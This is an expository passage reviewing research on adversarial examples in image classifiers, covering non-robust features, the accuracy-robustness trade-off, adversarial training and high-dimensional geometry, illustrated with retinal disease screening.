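Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, had already analysed such a sum mathematically. Suppose a photograph provides 10,000 weak features, each a random number with a variance of 1 and a mean of 0.03 for diseased eyes and −0.03 for healthy ones. The random variation almost hides this difference, so a diagnosis based on the sign of one feature would be right 51.2% of the time.

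The average of all 10,000 numbers still has a mean of 0.03 · y, but because the numbers are independent, averaging them divides the standard deviation by √10,000, which makes it 0.01. The mean is now three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average gives the right diagnosis 99.87% of the time.

If an attacker shifts every feature by 0.06 toward the wrong label, the mean of each feature in a diseased eye drops from 0.03 to −0.03, which is the normal mean for a healthy eye. Classifying by the average of the features is then right only 0.13% of the time. Each feature has moved by 6% of its standard deviation, so someone looking at any one of them could hardly detect the change.

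Tsipras and colleagues also included one strong feature, which equals y in 95% of cases and −y in the rest. Its values are +1 and −1, so a shift of 0.06 is too small to change its sign, and a classifier that used only this feature would be 95% accurate with or without an attack. A classifier has to use the weak features to do better than that on ordinary data. They proved that a classifier's accuracy under this attack is at most 19 times its error rate on ordinary data. A classifier with a 1% error rate on ordinary data is therefore at most 19% accurate under attack, and one with a 0.13% error rate is at most about 2.5% accurate.

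The factor of 19 arises because the strong feature is right 19 times as often as it is wrong. After the attack, a diseased eye typically has a strong feature that indicates disease and weak features that indicate health. In ordinary data, a healthy eye has the same combination when its strong feature is wrong. A very accurate classifier must label those eyes healthy, so it will label the attacked eye healthy too. If it instead labels some of those ordinary eyes diseased, it protects at most 19 times as many eyes under attack. More training data would not help, because the conflict is in the population itself.

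Adversarial training does help. Tsipras and colleagues proved that when the weak features have means of at least 0.04, a standard linear method gets more than 99% accuracy on ordinary data but less than 1% under attack. The same method trained with the adversarial loss relies on the strong feature and gets 95% on both. In their experiments with real pictures, adversarial training could improve ordinary accuracy when examples were scarce, but reduced it when there were many.

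Other researchers doubt that this conflict between accuracy and robustness is inevitable. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attack in the model does not produce proper adversarial examples. If an eye's strong feature is already misleading and the attacker also reverses the weak ones, all the evidence in the picture favours the other diagnosis, so it is reasonable for a classifier to change its answer. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that real image tasks do not inherently create the conflict, because pictures of different classes in the usual test sets are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. Ilyas and colleagues agree that the conflict need not arise, and give an example in which ordinary training produces an accurate but fragile classifier while adversarial training produces one that is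 perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Their explanation requires only that ordinary training uses non-robust features, even if it could have done without them.

### Removing the fragile features

Everything so far concerns invented data. Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain non-robust features by trying to separate them from the robust ones. They used CIFAR-10, which contains very small photographs in ten classes such as cats, deer and trucks, and Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger animal photographs in nine groups. They limited the overall size of a perturbation (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) instead of the change in each value. On CIFAR-10 the limit was usually 0.5, which comes to about 2.3 of the 255 brightness steps per value when spread evenly over the 3,072 values in one picture.

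They wanted a training set in which only robust features would be useful, and built it as follows.

1. Train a network adversarially. The outputs of its second-to-last layer serve as a list of robust features.
2. Take a training picture, for instance of a cat, and record these outputs.
3. Take another training picture at random, for instance of a truck, and adjust its pixels in 1,000 small steps until its outputs match the cat's as closely as possible.
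4. Label the result "cat", and repeat for the whole training set.

Any feature that the adversarially trained network doesn't use should keep roughly the same value as in the random starting picture, and that value is unrelated to the label. The researchers then trained a new network on these "robustified" pictures, without any attacks, and tested it on ordinary pictures. As a control, they repeated the procedure using the features of a normally trained network.

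| How the network was trained | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Under attack, size 0.25 | Under attack, size 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training on robustified pictures | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training on control pictures | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ilyas and colleagues changed only the pictures, and ordinary training then produced a network that withstood nearly half of the smaller attacks. They concluded that the vulnerability depends on the data as well as on the training method. The procedure also worked when the new network had a different design from the network that supplied the features, so the pictures were not simply transferring a copy of that network's parameters.

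A network trained on robustified pictures is still much weaker against attacks than an adversarially trained one, and the gap widens as attacks get stronger. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with a limit on how much the attack could change each pixel value. At a limit of 8/255, the adversarially trained network kept 61.6% accuracy, while the network trained on robustified pictures kept only 2.0%. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, had found similar weaknesses and took these as a sign that robust features in the data are not enough to make a network robust, and that the network itself has further flaws.

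Crawford and colleagues have a different explanation. They took the network trained on robustified pictures and used its features to build another set of pictures. These looked much more like those built from an ordinary network's features and showed little visible trace of their labeled class, so the non-robust features had apparently returned. The researchers think that a robust feature can itself consist of many non-robust ones, so a new network may learn these components without combining them in the same robust way. If so, nobody can completely remove non-robust features from a dataset, because what counts as a feature also depends on how a network processes the picture.

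### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

The better-known experiment does the opposite and leaves only non-robust features to learn from. Ilyas and colleagues started with an ordinary network and a picture of, say, a cat. They chose another class, such as deer, and used projected gradient descent to find a small perturbation that made the network classify the picture as a deer. They put the altered picture, which to a person is still clearly a cat, in a new training set with the label "deer". They did this for every training picture, trained a new network on the result, and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

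The researchers chose the wrong classes in two ways. In the random-target set, each picture got a class at random. In the fixed-target set, each picture got the class after its true one on the list, so every cat was labeled "deer" and every deer "dog".

| Training set | Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary pictures with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
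| Altered pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The new networks had learned to recognise real cats from training pictures in which no visible cat was labelled "cat". The perturbations must have contained something also found in ordinary pictures of the labelled class. The results held up on a newer test set for the same ten classes, where accuracy was 55% for random targets and 44% for fixed ones, so the networks hadn't merely fitted oddities of the original test set.

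The fixed-target result is lower, but it is stronger evidence. With random targets, visible features are unrelated to the label before the perturbation is added. The perturbation could introduce a faint visible clue, for instance by making a picture slightly bluer when the target is an aeroplane, and the new network could learn from that. With fixed targets, all pictures of one class get the same wrong label. A network that relied on the shape of a cat would learn to call it a deer, and it would get almost every ordinary picture wrong.

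Ilyas and colleagues measured how much of this wrong lesson the network had learned, by testing it on ordinary pictures whose labels they had also moved by one class. It scored 16.2%, against 43.7% with the true labels. They then built another fixed-target set with perturbations from an adversarially trained network, which should contain few non-robust features. The network trained on that set scored 5.8% with the true labels and 65.5% with the moved ones. So networks do learn from visible features when the perturbations contain little that is useful, but in the main experiment the new network relied mostly on invisible features.

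The equivalent experiment for diabetic retinopathy would be to alter every image of a diseased eye until a network classified it as healthy, then label it "healthy", and to do the reverse with every image of a healthy eye. A new network would then be trained on these images. An ophthalmologist would find every label wrong. If faint patterns outweighed the lesions in training, the new network would still diagnose most unaltered images correctly. Ilyas and colleagues argue that an explanation of a network's behaviour that mentions only patterns people recognise would therefore leave out part of what the network uses.

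### Leaks and copies

In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published several comments on this work, with replies from the original team. In one comment, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured how much visible features could have contributed to the result. Goh trained a simple classifier on only ten features, all provably robust. With the random-target set, it reached 23.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, so at least part of the 63.3% came from robust features that had leaked into the perturbations. This is a lower limit, because more complicated robust features might have leaked as well. With the fixed-target set, the same classifier scored 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. Goh found no leakage there and considered it plausible that non-robust features accounted for most of the 43.7%. The original team replied that they had created the fixed-target set partly to deal with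 leakage.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that the perturbations weren't necessary. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, had it label all 50,000 training pictures, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered pictures with their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set. In another version, a network that recognised handwritten digits assigned digit labels to pictures of clothing. A second network, trained only on the clothing pictures and those labels, read real digits with 91.04% accuracy.

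Wallace's explanation is distillation, in which one network's labels pass on what it has learned. If a half-trained network calls a horse on grass a frog, the label probably reveals that the network associates green with frogs, an association that is often right. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accepted this description and said that it supported their position, because a network can pass on a useful feature only if it has one.

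Wallace's results show that learning from wrong labels is not by itself proof of invisible patterns. In his experiment, the information was in the choice of label for each picture, but in the fixed-target set, the original class determines the label. Without the perturbations, a new network would learn to call every cat a deer, so anything it learns about real deer must come from the perturbations.

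Goh also found a problem with the definition of a non-robust feature. A feature could be the sum of the darkness of haemorrhages, which is useful and robust, and a fragile pattern unrelated to the disease. The sum still correlates with the diagnosis, and an attacker can reverse it through the fragile part, so it counts as useful and non-robust even though the fragile part carries no information about the disease. Engstrom and colleagues conceded that their definition allows this. However, the fixed-target experiment rules out such features as the main explanation, because an attack on one would change only the meaningless part, and a network couldn't learn anything true from that. There was still no definition that separated these features from ones whose fragile patterns are informative.

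### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

The most direct challenge came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, who constructed adversarial examples that seem to contain no useful feature at all. To fool one network, f, he first trained ten others, f₁ to f₁₀, for the same task. Then he searched for a perturbation that would lower the sum

ℓ( f(x + δ), wrong class ) + average of ℓ( fᵢ(x + δ), right class )

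where ℓ is the loss. A perturbation succeeds on this measure if f gives the chosen wrong answer while the other ten still give the right one. A pattern that really indicated the wrong class would probably mislead all of them, so the search tends to avoid such patterns.

With changes to each value limited to 8/255, Nakkiran's attack fooled the original network 98.6% of the time, about as often as standard projected gradient descent. But it fooled a newly trained network in the same way only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the standard attack. He then repeated the fixed-target experiment. Training on his examples gave 2.5% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10, compared with 23.7% for standard ones. The network scored 75.9% when he shifted the test labels by one class, so it had mostly learned to predict the shifted labels.

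Nakkiran also showed that a network can become fragile when the data contain no fragile features. In his example, pictures are either nearly all black or nearly all white, with slight random noise in the pixels, and one label in ten is wrong. A simple rule could classify them robustly. But when he trained a large network on 10,000 such pictures until it reproduced almost every label, including the wrong ones, a tiny perturbation was enough to reverse its answer on almost every test picture. After a single pass through the data, the same network had still been robust. To reproduce the wrong labels, it had to bend its function sharply around individual pictures. (Medical labels often contain errors too, as the disagreements among ophthalmologists show.)

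Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They argued that some do, including those that standard attacks find, so fixing overfitting and other faults won't get rid of the problem. Both sides therefore accept that some adversarial examples come from useful features and others don't. The title of the original paper overstates the position of Engstrom and colleagues.

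Nakkiran's results with the standard attack also qualify the original finding. On his fixed-target set, a network scored 23.7% with the true labels and 40.4% with the moved ones, so it had relied more on visible features than on invisible ones. Ilyas and colleagues had found the reverse, and so did Nakkiran when he instead limited the overall size of the perturbation, as they had. The network then scored 33.2% with the true labels and 27.3% with the moved ones. Crawford and colleagues also repeated the experiment and got 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. The basic effect can be reproduced, but its strength depends on the network and the attack.

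### Why the same perturbation fools different networks

Non-robust features may also explain why perturbations transfer between networks. If a faint pattern accompanies a class, it will be present in any large sample of pictures, and networks trained on separate samples will tend to learn it independently. A perturbation that reverses the pattern will then cause errors in all of them. Szegedy and colleagues' experiment with two halves of a digit collection is consistent with this explanation. In Tsipras and colleagues' model, transfer follows directly because any accurate classifier must use the same weak features, so an attacker can shift them without knowing which classifier will receive the picture.

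Ilyas and colleagues tested this idea with five network designs. They trained each on the fixed-target set, whose perturbations came from a design called ResNet-50, and measured how well it did on ordinary pictures. A high score suggests that the design readily learns the same non-robust features as ResNet-50. They also trained each design normally and tried to fool it with adversarial examples made for ResNet-50. The designs that scored higher in the first test were easier to fool in the second. Five designs are not many, but Nakkiran's examples fit the same trend, since they rarely fool other networks and networks can learn almost nothing from them.

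Li and colleagues made adversarial examples for networks with different designs and training methods. The examples transferred well between designs when both networks had learned from labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even if they had the same design. If the features were simply in the data for any learner to find, transfer should depend less on the training method.

### Do other ways of learning find the same patterns?

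Li and colleagues used this as part of a broader objection that a useful feature should help with more than predicting labels. They pointed out that a network can also learn from a meaningless mark if someone stamps it on every training picture of one class. So they compared ordinary training with three methods that train on pictures without labels.

- In contrastive learning, a network learns to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same picture and different outputs for different pictures.
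- In masked image modelling, it learns to fill in parts of a picture that the researchers have covered.
- In diffusion, it learns to remove random noise from a picture.

The researchers used each training method on ordinary pictures, on robustified ones, and on pictures with the features of an ordinary network, like those in Ilyas and colleagues' control. They then added a simple classifier on top of each trained network, measured how accurately it named the objects, and divided the accuracy for each special set by the accuracy for ordinary pictures. For robust features on CIFAR-10, the ratio was at least 0.791 with every method. For non-robust features, it was high with ordinary training but fell to 0.307 with the worst method. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the lowest ratios were 0.672 for robust features and 0.134 for non-robust ones. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust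 features are not "real" features, and are closer to shortcuts that work for a single way of learning.

The result doesn't contradict the definition that Ilyas and colleagues used. They called a feature useful if it correlates with the right answer in new pictures, and a pattern can do so even if a network that fills in missing patches never learns it. Such a network may not learn the pattern because a change of half a step in each pixel helps very little with reconstructing pixels, whereas it may help a lot with predicting labels. Engstrom and colleagues had also said that only some kinds of network might be able to learn these features. Whether another method would have ignored the pattern matters little for understanding why a diagnostic network fails, but it matters more to someone who hopes to learn about the disease from what the network has found.

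### Why training might prefer faint patterns

The experiments show that networks can learn non-robust features, and often do so when robust ones are available. Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a mathematical model of why this happens. It has two classes, each a cloud of points with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) spread. The clouds have different centres but the same shape, wide in some directions and narrow in others. The best classifier measures distance relative to the cloud's width in each direction. A small difference in a narrow direction is strong evidence of a point's class, because points in the same class hardly vary there. An attacker who can move a point by the same limited distance in any direction therefore has the most effect by moving it in a narrow one.

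Suppose the area of visible damage differs by 2 units between the average diseased eye and the average healthy eye, with a standard deviation of 1 unit within each group. A faint texture differs by only 0.04 units, but its standard deviation is 0.01. The texture separates the groups by four standard deviations and the damage by two, so the best classifier relies mainly on the texture. An attacker who can change a photograph by 0.05 units can barely change the measured area of damage, but can shift the texture by more than the average difference between the groups.

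In this model, vulnerability comes from the mismatch between the two ways of measuring distance. For a given total spread, vulnerability is smallest when the clouds are perfectly round. Adversarial training finds the same centres as ordinary training but models the clouds as rounder than they are, so the classifier relies less on the directions in which the clouds are narrow. The direction in which the classifier's score changes fastest can also lie closer to the line between the two centres. This may be why Tsipras and colleagues found that the gradients of adversarially trained networks look more like recognisable parts of the picture.

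In the example, the network relies on the texture because it is better evidence than the damage. Li and Li (2025), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, show that training can make a network rely on non-robust features even when robust ones would work just as well. They divide each picture into patches. A few patches contain a strong, robust feature of the class, such as a cat's ear, and many contain a weak, non-robust one, such as a faint texture in the fur. A network could classify ordinary pictures almost perfectly using only the robust features or only the non-robust ones.

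The outcome depends on which weight grows faster. Early in training, in their two-layer network, the growth in the weight for a feature is roughly proportional to

(current weight)² · (sum of the cubes of the feature's strength in each patch)

In one simulation, a picture had 16 patches. One contained the robust feature with a strength of 2, and the other 15 contained the non-robust feature with a strength of 1. The cubed strengths add up to 2³ = 8 for the robust feature and 15 · 1³ = 15 for the non-robust one, so the non-robust weight grows faster. Because growth increases with the square of the weight, the gap keeps widening. Soon the network classifies the training pictures correctly, and the loss and gradient approach zero. Training effectively stops before the network has learned much about the robust feature.

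Adversarial training starts the same way. But once the network relies on the non-robust feature, the attack can cancel that feature in every patch, and the feature's weight stops growing. The loss stays high, so the weight of the robust feature keeps growing until it dominates. In the simulation, this switch came after about 150 passes through the data. Li and Li then measured both kinds of feature in networks trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers. With ordinary training, the networks mainly learned non-robust features. Adversarial training suppressed these and strengthened the robust ones.

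The proof depends on the assumption that weak features are numerous enough to outweigh strong ones. If the robust feature in the simulation had a strength of 3, its sum would be 27 and it should win. The proof also covers only a two-layer network and a one-step attack. The assumption seems reasonable for a fundus photograph, where a few small lesions may be the only visible signs of disease, but whether the rest of the retina contains enough faint information is something that researchers would have to measure. (Other work looks for the cause in the geometry of high-dimensional inputs, or in a general tendency of training to settle on shortcuts.)

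### Telling the two kinds apart

In a 2026 study, Crawford and colleagues estimated how often adversarial examples come from useful features and how often they come from flaws in one particular network. They call an adversarial example a bug if it doesn't work by adding or removing features of the data. To identify bugs, they trained four more networks with the same design and data as the attacked network, but with different random starting parameters. They measured how much the perturbation changed the four networks' average prediction, then divided that change by the typical difference in prediction between ordinary pictures of the two classes. A result near 1 means that the perturbation changes the other networks' predictions about as much as switching to an ordinary picture of the other class would. A result near 0 means that the perturbation affects only the network it was made for.

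Attacks with a result below 0.1 are probably bugs, and the table gives their share of the successful attacks on CIFAR-10. The last column is for networks trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for parameters where the loss stays low even if the parameters change slightly.

| Largest change in each value | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware minimisation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
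| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Most of the successful attacks at 1/255 were bugs, and almost none at 8/255 were. Changing a feature of the data apparently takes a larger perturbation than exploiting a flaw in one network, and standard attacks mostly change features when the perturbation limit is large enough. This fits both earlier results, since Nakkiran had to steer his search away from useful features to find bugs at 8/255.

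The two kinds also respond differently to changes in training method. Sharpness-aware minimisation removed many of the bugs, but manipulating features still took an average change of 0.013 per value, the same as with ordinary training. Adversarial training raised that figure to 0.051 and gave some protection against bugs. An engineer who tests a network only with very small perturbations could therefore fix most of the failures without reducing the network's reliance on fragile features.

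Crawford and colleagues' measure assumes that networks with different random starts learn much the same features, which may not be true for every task. They also found that the two kinds of adversarial example respond differently to random cropping, flipping, rotation and colour changes. Standard examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, while examples made with Nakkiran's method went back to the right label 85.7% of the time.

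The available evidence on eye photographs is mixed. Attacks transferred almost perfectly between Finlayson and colleagues' two retinopathy networks, which suggests that both had learned the same features, though the networks were unusually alike. But adding random noise to attacked eye photographs tends to restore the right diagnosis, which is how bugs behave, and Ma and colleagues' attacks succeeded at 1/255, a size at which most of the successful attacks on CIFAR-10 were bugs. Training a network on relabelled fundus photographs, with fixed targets, would be a more direct test.

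## Is the vulnerability a consequence of high-dimensional inputs?

A fundus photograph reaches the network as 268,203 numbers, so it can be treated as a single point in a space with that many dimensions. The distance between two photographs, calculated as in ordinary geometry, measures the overall size of the change that turns one into the other. In the work on non-robust features, researchers look for the cause of adversarial examples in what a network learns. In 2018, several groups looked at the space instead and proved that, under certain assumptions about the data, nearly every input lies close to one that the classifier gets wrong, whatever the classifier's design or training.

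If photographs of eyes met these assumptions, better training could not make a screening network robust, except perhaps by removing nearly all its errors.

### Distance in many dimensions

In high dimensions, nearly all the points at distance 1 from a centre lie close to the equator, whichever direction is chosen as north. On an ordinary globe of radius 1, 10% of the surface lies within a height of 0.1 above or below the plane of the equator. In 500 dimensions, about 97% does. This is because the height is just one of a point's coordinates, and the squares of all the coordinates must add up to 1. With 500 coordinates, a typical one is only about 1/√500, or 0.045.

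Suppose a classifier gives one label to the northern half of a sphere with radius 1 and another to the southern half. A move of about 0.1 can change the label for only 10% of the points on a sphere in three dimensions, but for 97% of the points on one in 500 dimensions. A more complicated boundary would not help, because the isoperimetric inequality shows that any region covering half the sphere has at least as many points just outside it as a half-sphere does. Mathematicians call this crowding of points near every such boundary "concentration of measure".

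*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) notes that two random points on a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1 are nearly always far apart, at a distance of about √2, or 1.41. A point can therefore be far from every training example and still be very close to a boundary.

### A classifier that is almost never wrong

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested this on an artificial task in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. They placed one sphere inside another in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and trained a network to tell which sphere a point was on. After training on 50 million points, the network made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. But when the researchers started from random points on the inner sphere and searched with projected gradient descent, they found misclassified points an average of 0.18 away, while the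 closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. The misclassified points were also on the sphere, so they were ordinary inputs. The same search found no mistakes with fewer than 100 dimensions.

Gilmer and colleagues then proved a limit that applies to any classifier on this task. Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that the classifier gets wrong, and n the number of dimensions.

1. For a given μ, the errors are farthest from the other points, on average, if they all sit together in a round cap at one pole. (This also follows from an isoperimetric inequality.)
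2. In many dimensions, the height of a random point approximately follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√n. If μ is 1%, the cap starts 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, at a height of 2.33/√n.
3. Nearly all points are close to the equator, so their average distance from the cap is about 2.33/√n.

Any other arrangement of the errors brings them closer. On a sphere of radius 1, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about z/√n, where a share μ of a bell curve lies more than z standard deviations above the mean. This gives the following limits.

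| Dimensions | 1% of points wrong | One point in ten million wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0.104 | 0.233 |
| 3,072 | 0.042 | 0.094 |
| 268,203 | 0.0045 | 0.010 |

Cutting the error rate by a factor of 100,000 little more than doubles the distance. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on this task and found that their distances were close to the largest possible for their error rates, so even their few errors made about that much fragility unavoidable.

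The limit does not apply to a classifier with no errors. The simplest of the three designs can only learn an ellipsoidal boundary, and with an unlimited supply of fresh points it learned a perfect one. When it was trained on a million points, its boundary was wrong along most of the 500 axes. These faults cancelled out for a typical point, so the network looked flawless in tests, but an attacker could cause an error by moving a point along the faulty axes. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* also describes a method that produces a nearly perfect classifier for the two spheres, even under attack. Adversarial examples are therefore avoidable on the task that made them look inevitable, though common methods have trouble avoiding them.

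### What the theorems assume about pictures

Photographs do not lie on a sphere. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar result for the cube that contains every possible picture with values between 0 and 1. They assume that the pictures of a class spread out over the cube and don't crowd together too much. Let U be the greatest density of the class anywhere in the cube, on a scale where a perfectly even spread has a density of 1. If the classifier gives the class's label to no more than half of the cube, then for a random picture from that class the probability is at least

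1 − U · e^(−2πε²) / (2πε)

that the classifier gets it wrong or that a picture with a different label lies within a distance of ε. Here ε limits the total distance, not the change in each value. (For a limit on each value, the guarantee is much weaker.)

With U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is 99.97%. A distance of 1 is tiny in a cube whose diagonal is 518. Spread evenly over a fundus photograph, it changes each value by about half a brightness step.

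But a class with U = 1 consists of pure noise, in which each pixel is independent of its neighbours. If every value in a class's pictures stayed in the darker half of its range, and the pictures were spread evenly over that part of the cube, they would fill only 1/2^268,203 of the whole, and U would be 2^268,203. The theorem would then guarantee nothing until ε reached about 172, an average change of a third of the way from black to white. Real photographs are far more restricted, because neighbouring pixels usually have nearly the same colour.

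Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, make a different assumption. They suppose that a smooth generator produces the pictures. It takes k random numbers from a bell curve, like the settings of k dials, and turns them into a picture, and a small turn of the dials changes the picture only a little. Let L be the largest change in the picture per unit of turn. For any classifier that puts at most half of the pictures in each class, the share of pictures within a distance η of one with a different label is at least

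1 − √(π/2) · e^(−(η/L)²/2)

At η = 2L this is 83%. Fawzi and colleagues scale the pictures so that a typical one has size about √k. If L is 1, the perturbation is a fifth of the picture's size with 100 dials and a fiftieth with 10,000. The number of pixels doesn't appear in the formula, so on this account a photograph isn't fragile merely because it has many pixels. Fawzi and colleagues also proved that two accurate classifiers must share many of their adversarial perturbations, which offers another reason attacks transfer.

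### Pictures leave most of the space empty

These theorems apply to every way of labelling images, including a person's. But an ophthalmologist's diagnosis does not change when every pixel value moves by one step. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if human vision resists small changes, a smooth generator with very many latent variables cannot accurately describe natural images. Human vision would then also be evidence that a robust classifier can exist.

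Measurements of real image collections also suggest that pictures vary in surprisingly few ways. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) estimates that ImageNet photographs have between 26 and 43 intrinsic dimensions, although each contains 150,528 values. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) estimates between 7 and 16 for single classes of CIFAR-10, whose pictures have 3,072 values. These are estimates of the dimension of the data manifold, a thin, possibly curved surface that contains nearly all the pictures.

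Shafahi and colleagues used a thought experiment to separate the number of dimensions from the variety of the pictures. Replacing every pixel of a 28-by-28 handwritten digit with a block of four identical pixels produces a picture with four times as many dimensions but no new content. The researchers proved that the total size of the perturbation needed to fool every possible classifier doubles, as does the total size of the picture itself, so the larger digits are no more vulnerable in principle.

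In Shafahi and colleagues' experiments, adversarially trained networks behaved as the proof predicts. Ordinary networks became easier to fool as the digits grew, which the researchers attributed to weaknesses in training. They also compared digits enlarged to 3,136 values with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072. Despite the similar number of dimensions, the CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. The researchers think this is largely because the photographs are more complex.

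Trained networks are also much more fragile than the geometry requires. Fawzi and colleagues approximated CIFAR-10 with a generator that had 100 input variables, and calculated that a quarter of the pictures must have an adversarial perturbation no larger than 10% of the picture's magnitude. The measured figure was 0.02% for an ordinary network and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one. Gilmer and colleagues found a smaller gap for handwritten digits. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the digits and was an average distance of 6.59 from them. A real network got 0.7% of the digits wrong, but its errors were only 1.3 away.

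High-dimensional geometry therefore limits robustness, but existing networks are far from that limit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the result about spheres as a warning, not as proof that robustness on real images is impossible.

### Directions in which the data never vary

A network may be vulnerable partly because its training data leaves much of the input space empty. For example, the corners of a fundus photograph are always black. If a network has separate weights for every pixel, the gradient for each first-layer weight is proportional to the value of its pixel, which is 0 for a black pixel. Training therefore never changes the weights for the corner pixels, and they keep their random initial values. This does no harm on ordinary photographs, because the network multiplies these weights by 0. But an attacker can choose which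 corner pixels to brighten so that thousands of these weights push the score in the same direction.

The same thing happens with any combination of pixels that never varies. If two neighbouring pixels always had the same value, for instance, training would never adjust the network's response to the difference between them. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, worked out the consequences for data that lie on a flat surface with d dimensions inside a space with D dimensions. The remaining D − d directions are off the data. For a network whose first layer has m units, k of them active on a given input, they proved that the gradient in these off-data directions almost certainly has a size of at least

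√( (k/m) · (D − d) / (2D) )

If half the units are active and d is much smaller than D, this is about 0.5. Suppose the network gives an input a score of 5, and a negative score means the other class. If the network is roughly linear nearby, a perturbation of size 10 is enough to reverse the answer. By comparison, an input with 268,203 values of about 1 has a size of 518. A second theorem confirms, with a looser constant, that such perturbations exist and that one direction works for every input on the surface.

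Real data are not quite so flat. Melamed and colleagues found that 98 directions account for 90% of the variation in CIFAR-10 and 216 for 95%, so most directions still contain some variation, though very little. Their proof also requires that training changes only the first layer and that the off-data directions greatly outnumber its units. Most image networks are convolutional. They apply the same small set of weights all over the picture, so black corners don't have weights of their own. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, proved that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples too, but this does not establish how much of that initial fragility survives training.

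If leftover random weights are the problem, engineers can shrink them by starting training with smaller weights or by adding a penalty on large weights to the loss. The penalty multiplies every untouched weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step. If that number is 0.9999, a weight falls to 0.25% of its starting value after 60,000 steps. Melamed and colleagues tried smaller starting weights on handwritten digits that they had reduced to 32 dimensions. The network became harder to fool with perturbations outside those 32 dimensions, but perturbations within them worked almost as well as before.

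This mechanism can account for only some of the known facts. Two networks with different random starts would have different leftover weights, so there is no particular reason why a perturbation that exploited one network's leftover weights would fool the other. Networks that start from the same ImageNet parameters would share some of these weights, which may be one reason why attacks transfer so well between them. A direction in which the data never vary also carries no information about the right answer, so the mechanism cannot explain how Ilyas and colleagues' networks learned to recognise real cats from perturbations alone.

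### Mistakes among natural-looking pictures

Several researchers have suspected that all adversarial examples lie outside the set of legitimate pictures, and *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* tested this. It mainly used the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, which a program shifted, stretched, sheared and rotated. Because the program could produce every legitimate picture, the researchers could search for the one closest to each adversarial example. It was almost always the original picture, so the attack had moved the picture away from the legitimate ones almost at a right angle. A rougher test on real handwritten characters gave the same result. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) reports similar directions in small artificial examples.

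The researchers then attacked the program's settings instead of the pixels, so that every altered picture was still a proper letter, and again found adversarial examples. For handwriting and photographs of clothing, where no such program exists, they trained networks to generate realistic pictures of one class at a time. The successful attacks made visible changes, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. These examples were significantly harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples, and usually changed the pixels more.

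So a network is easiest to fool with pictures that lie off the data, but it can also be fooled with natural-looking ones. The paper treats mistakes on natural-looking pictures as ordinary test errors that an attacker has searched for, and it reports that training on them improves accuracy on new pictures. The mistakes that Gilmer and colleagues found were also of this kind, since they lay on the sphere that the data came from. Removing every weakness in the off-data directions would still leave these errors.

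### How much of the space does a network call a cat?

The estimates of 10 or 20 dimensions describe photographs that exist. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) instead measures how much of the space of possible images a network assigns to each class. For a class such as "cat", this set contains every possible image to which the network gives a probability above 90% of being a cat, including images that nobody would ever take. The paper calls this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class.

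Nobody can list all these images, so the researchers drew samples from the set. They started each search from an image of pure noise, with each value an independent random number between 0 and 1. They then followed the gradient in many steps, as an attack does, but they did so to raise the probability of "cat" and let the values change by any amount within that range. They kept the image once the probability passed 90%.

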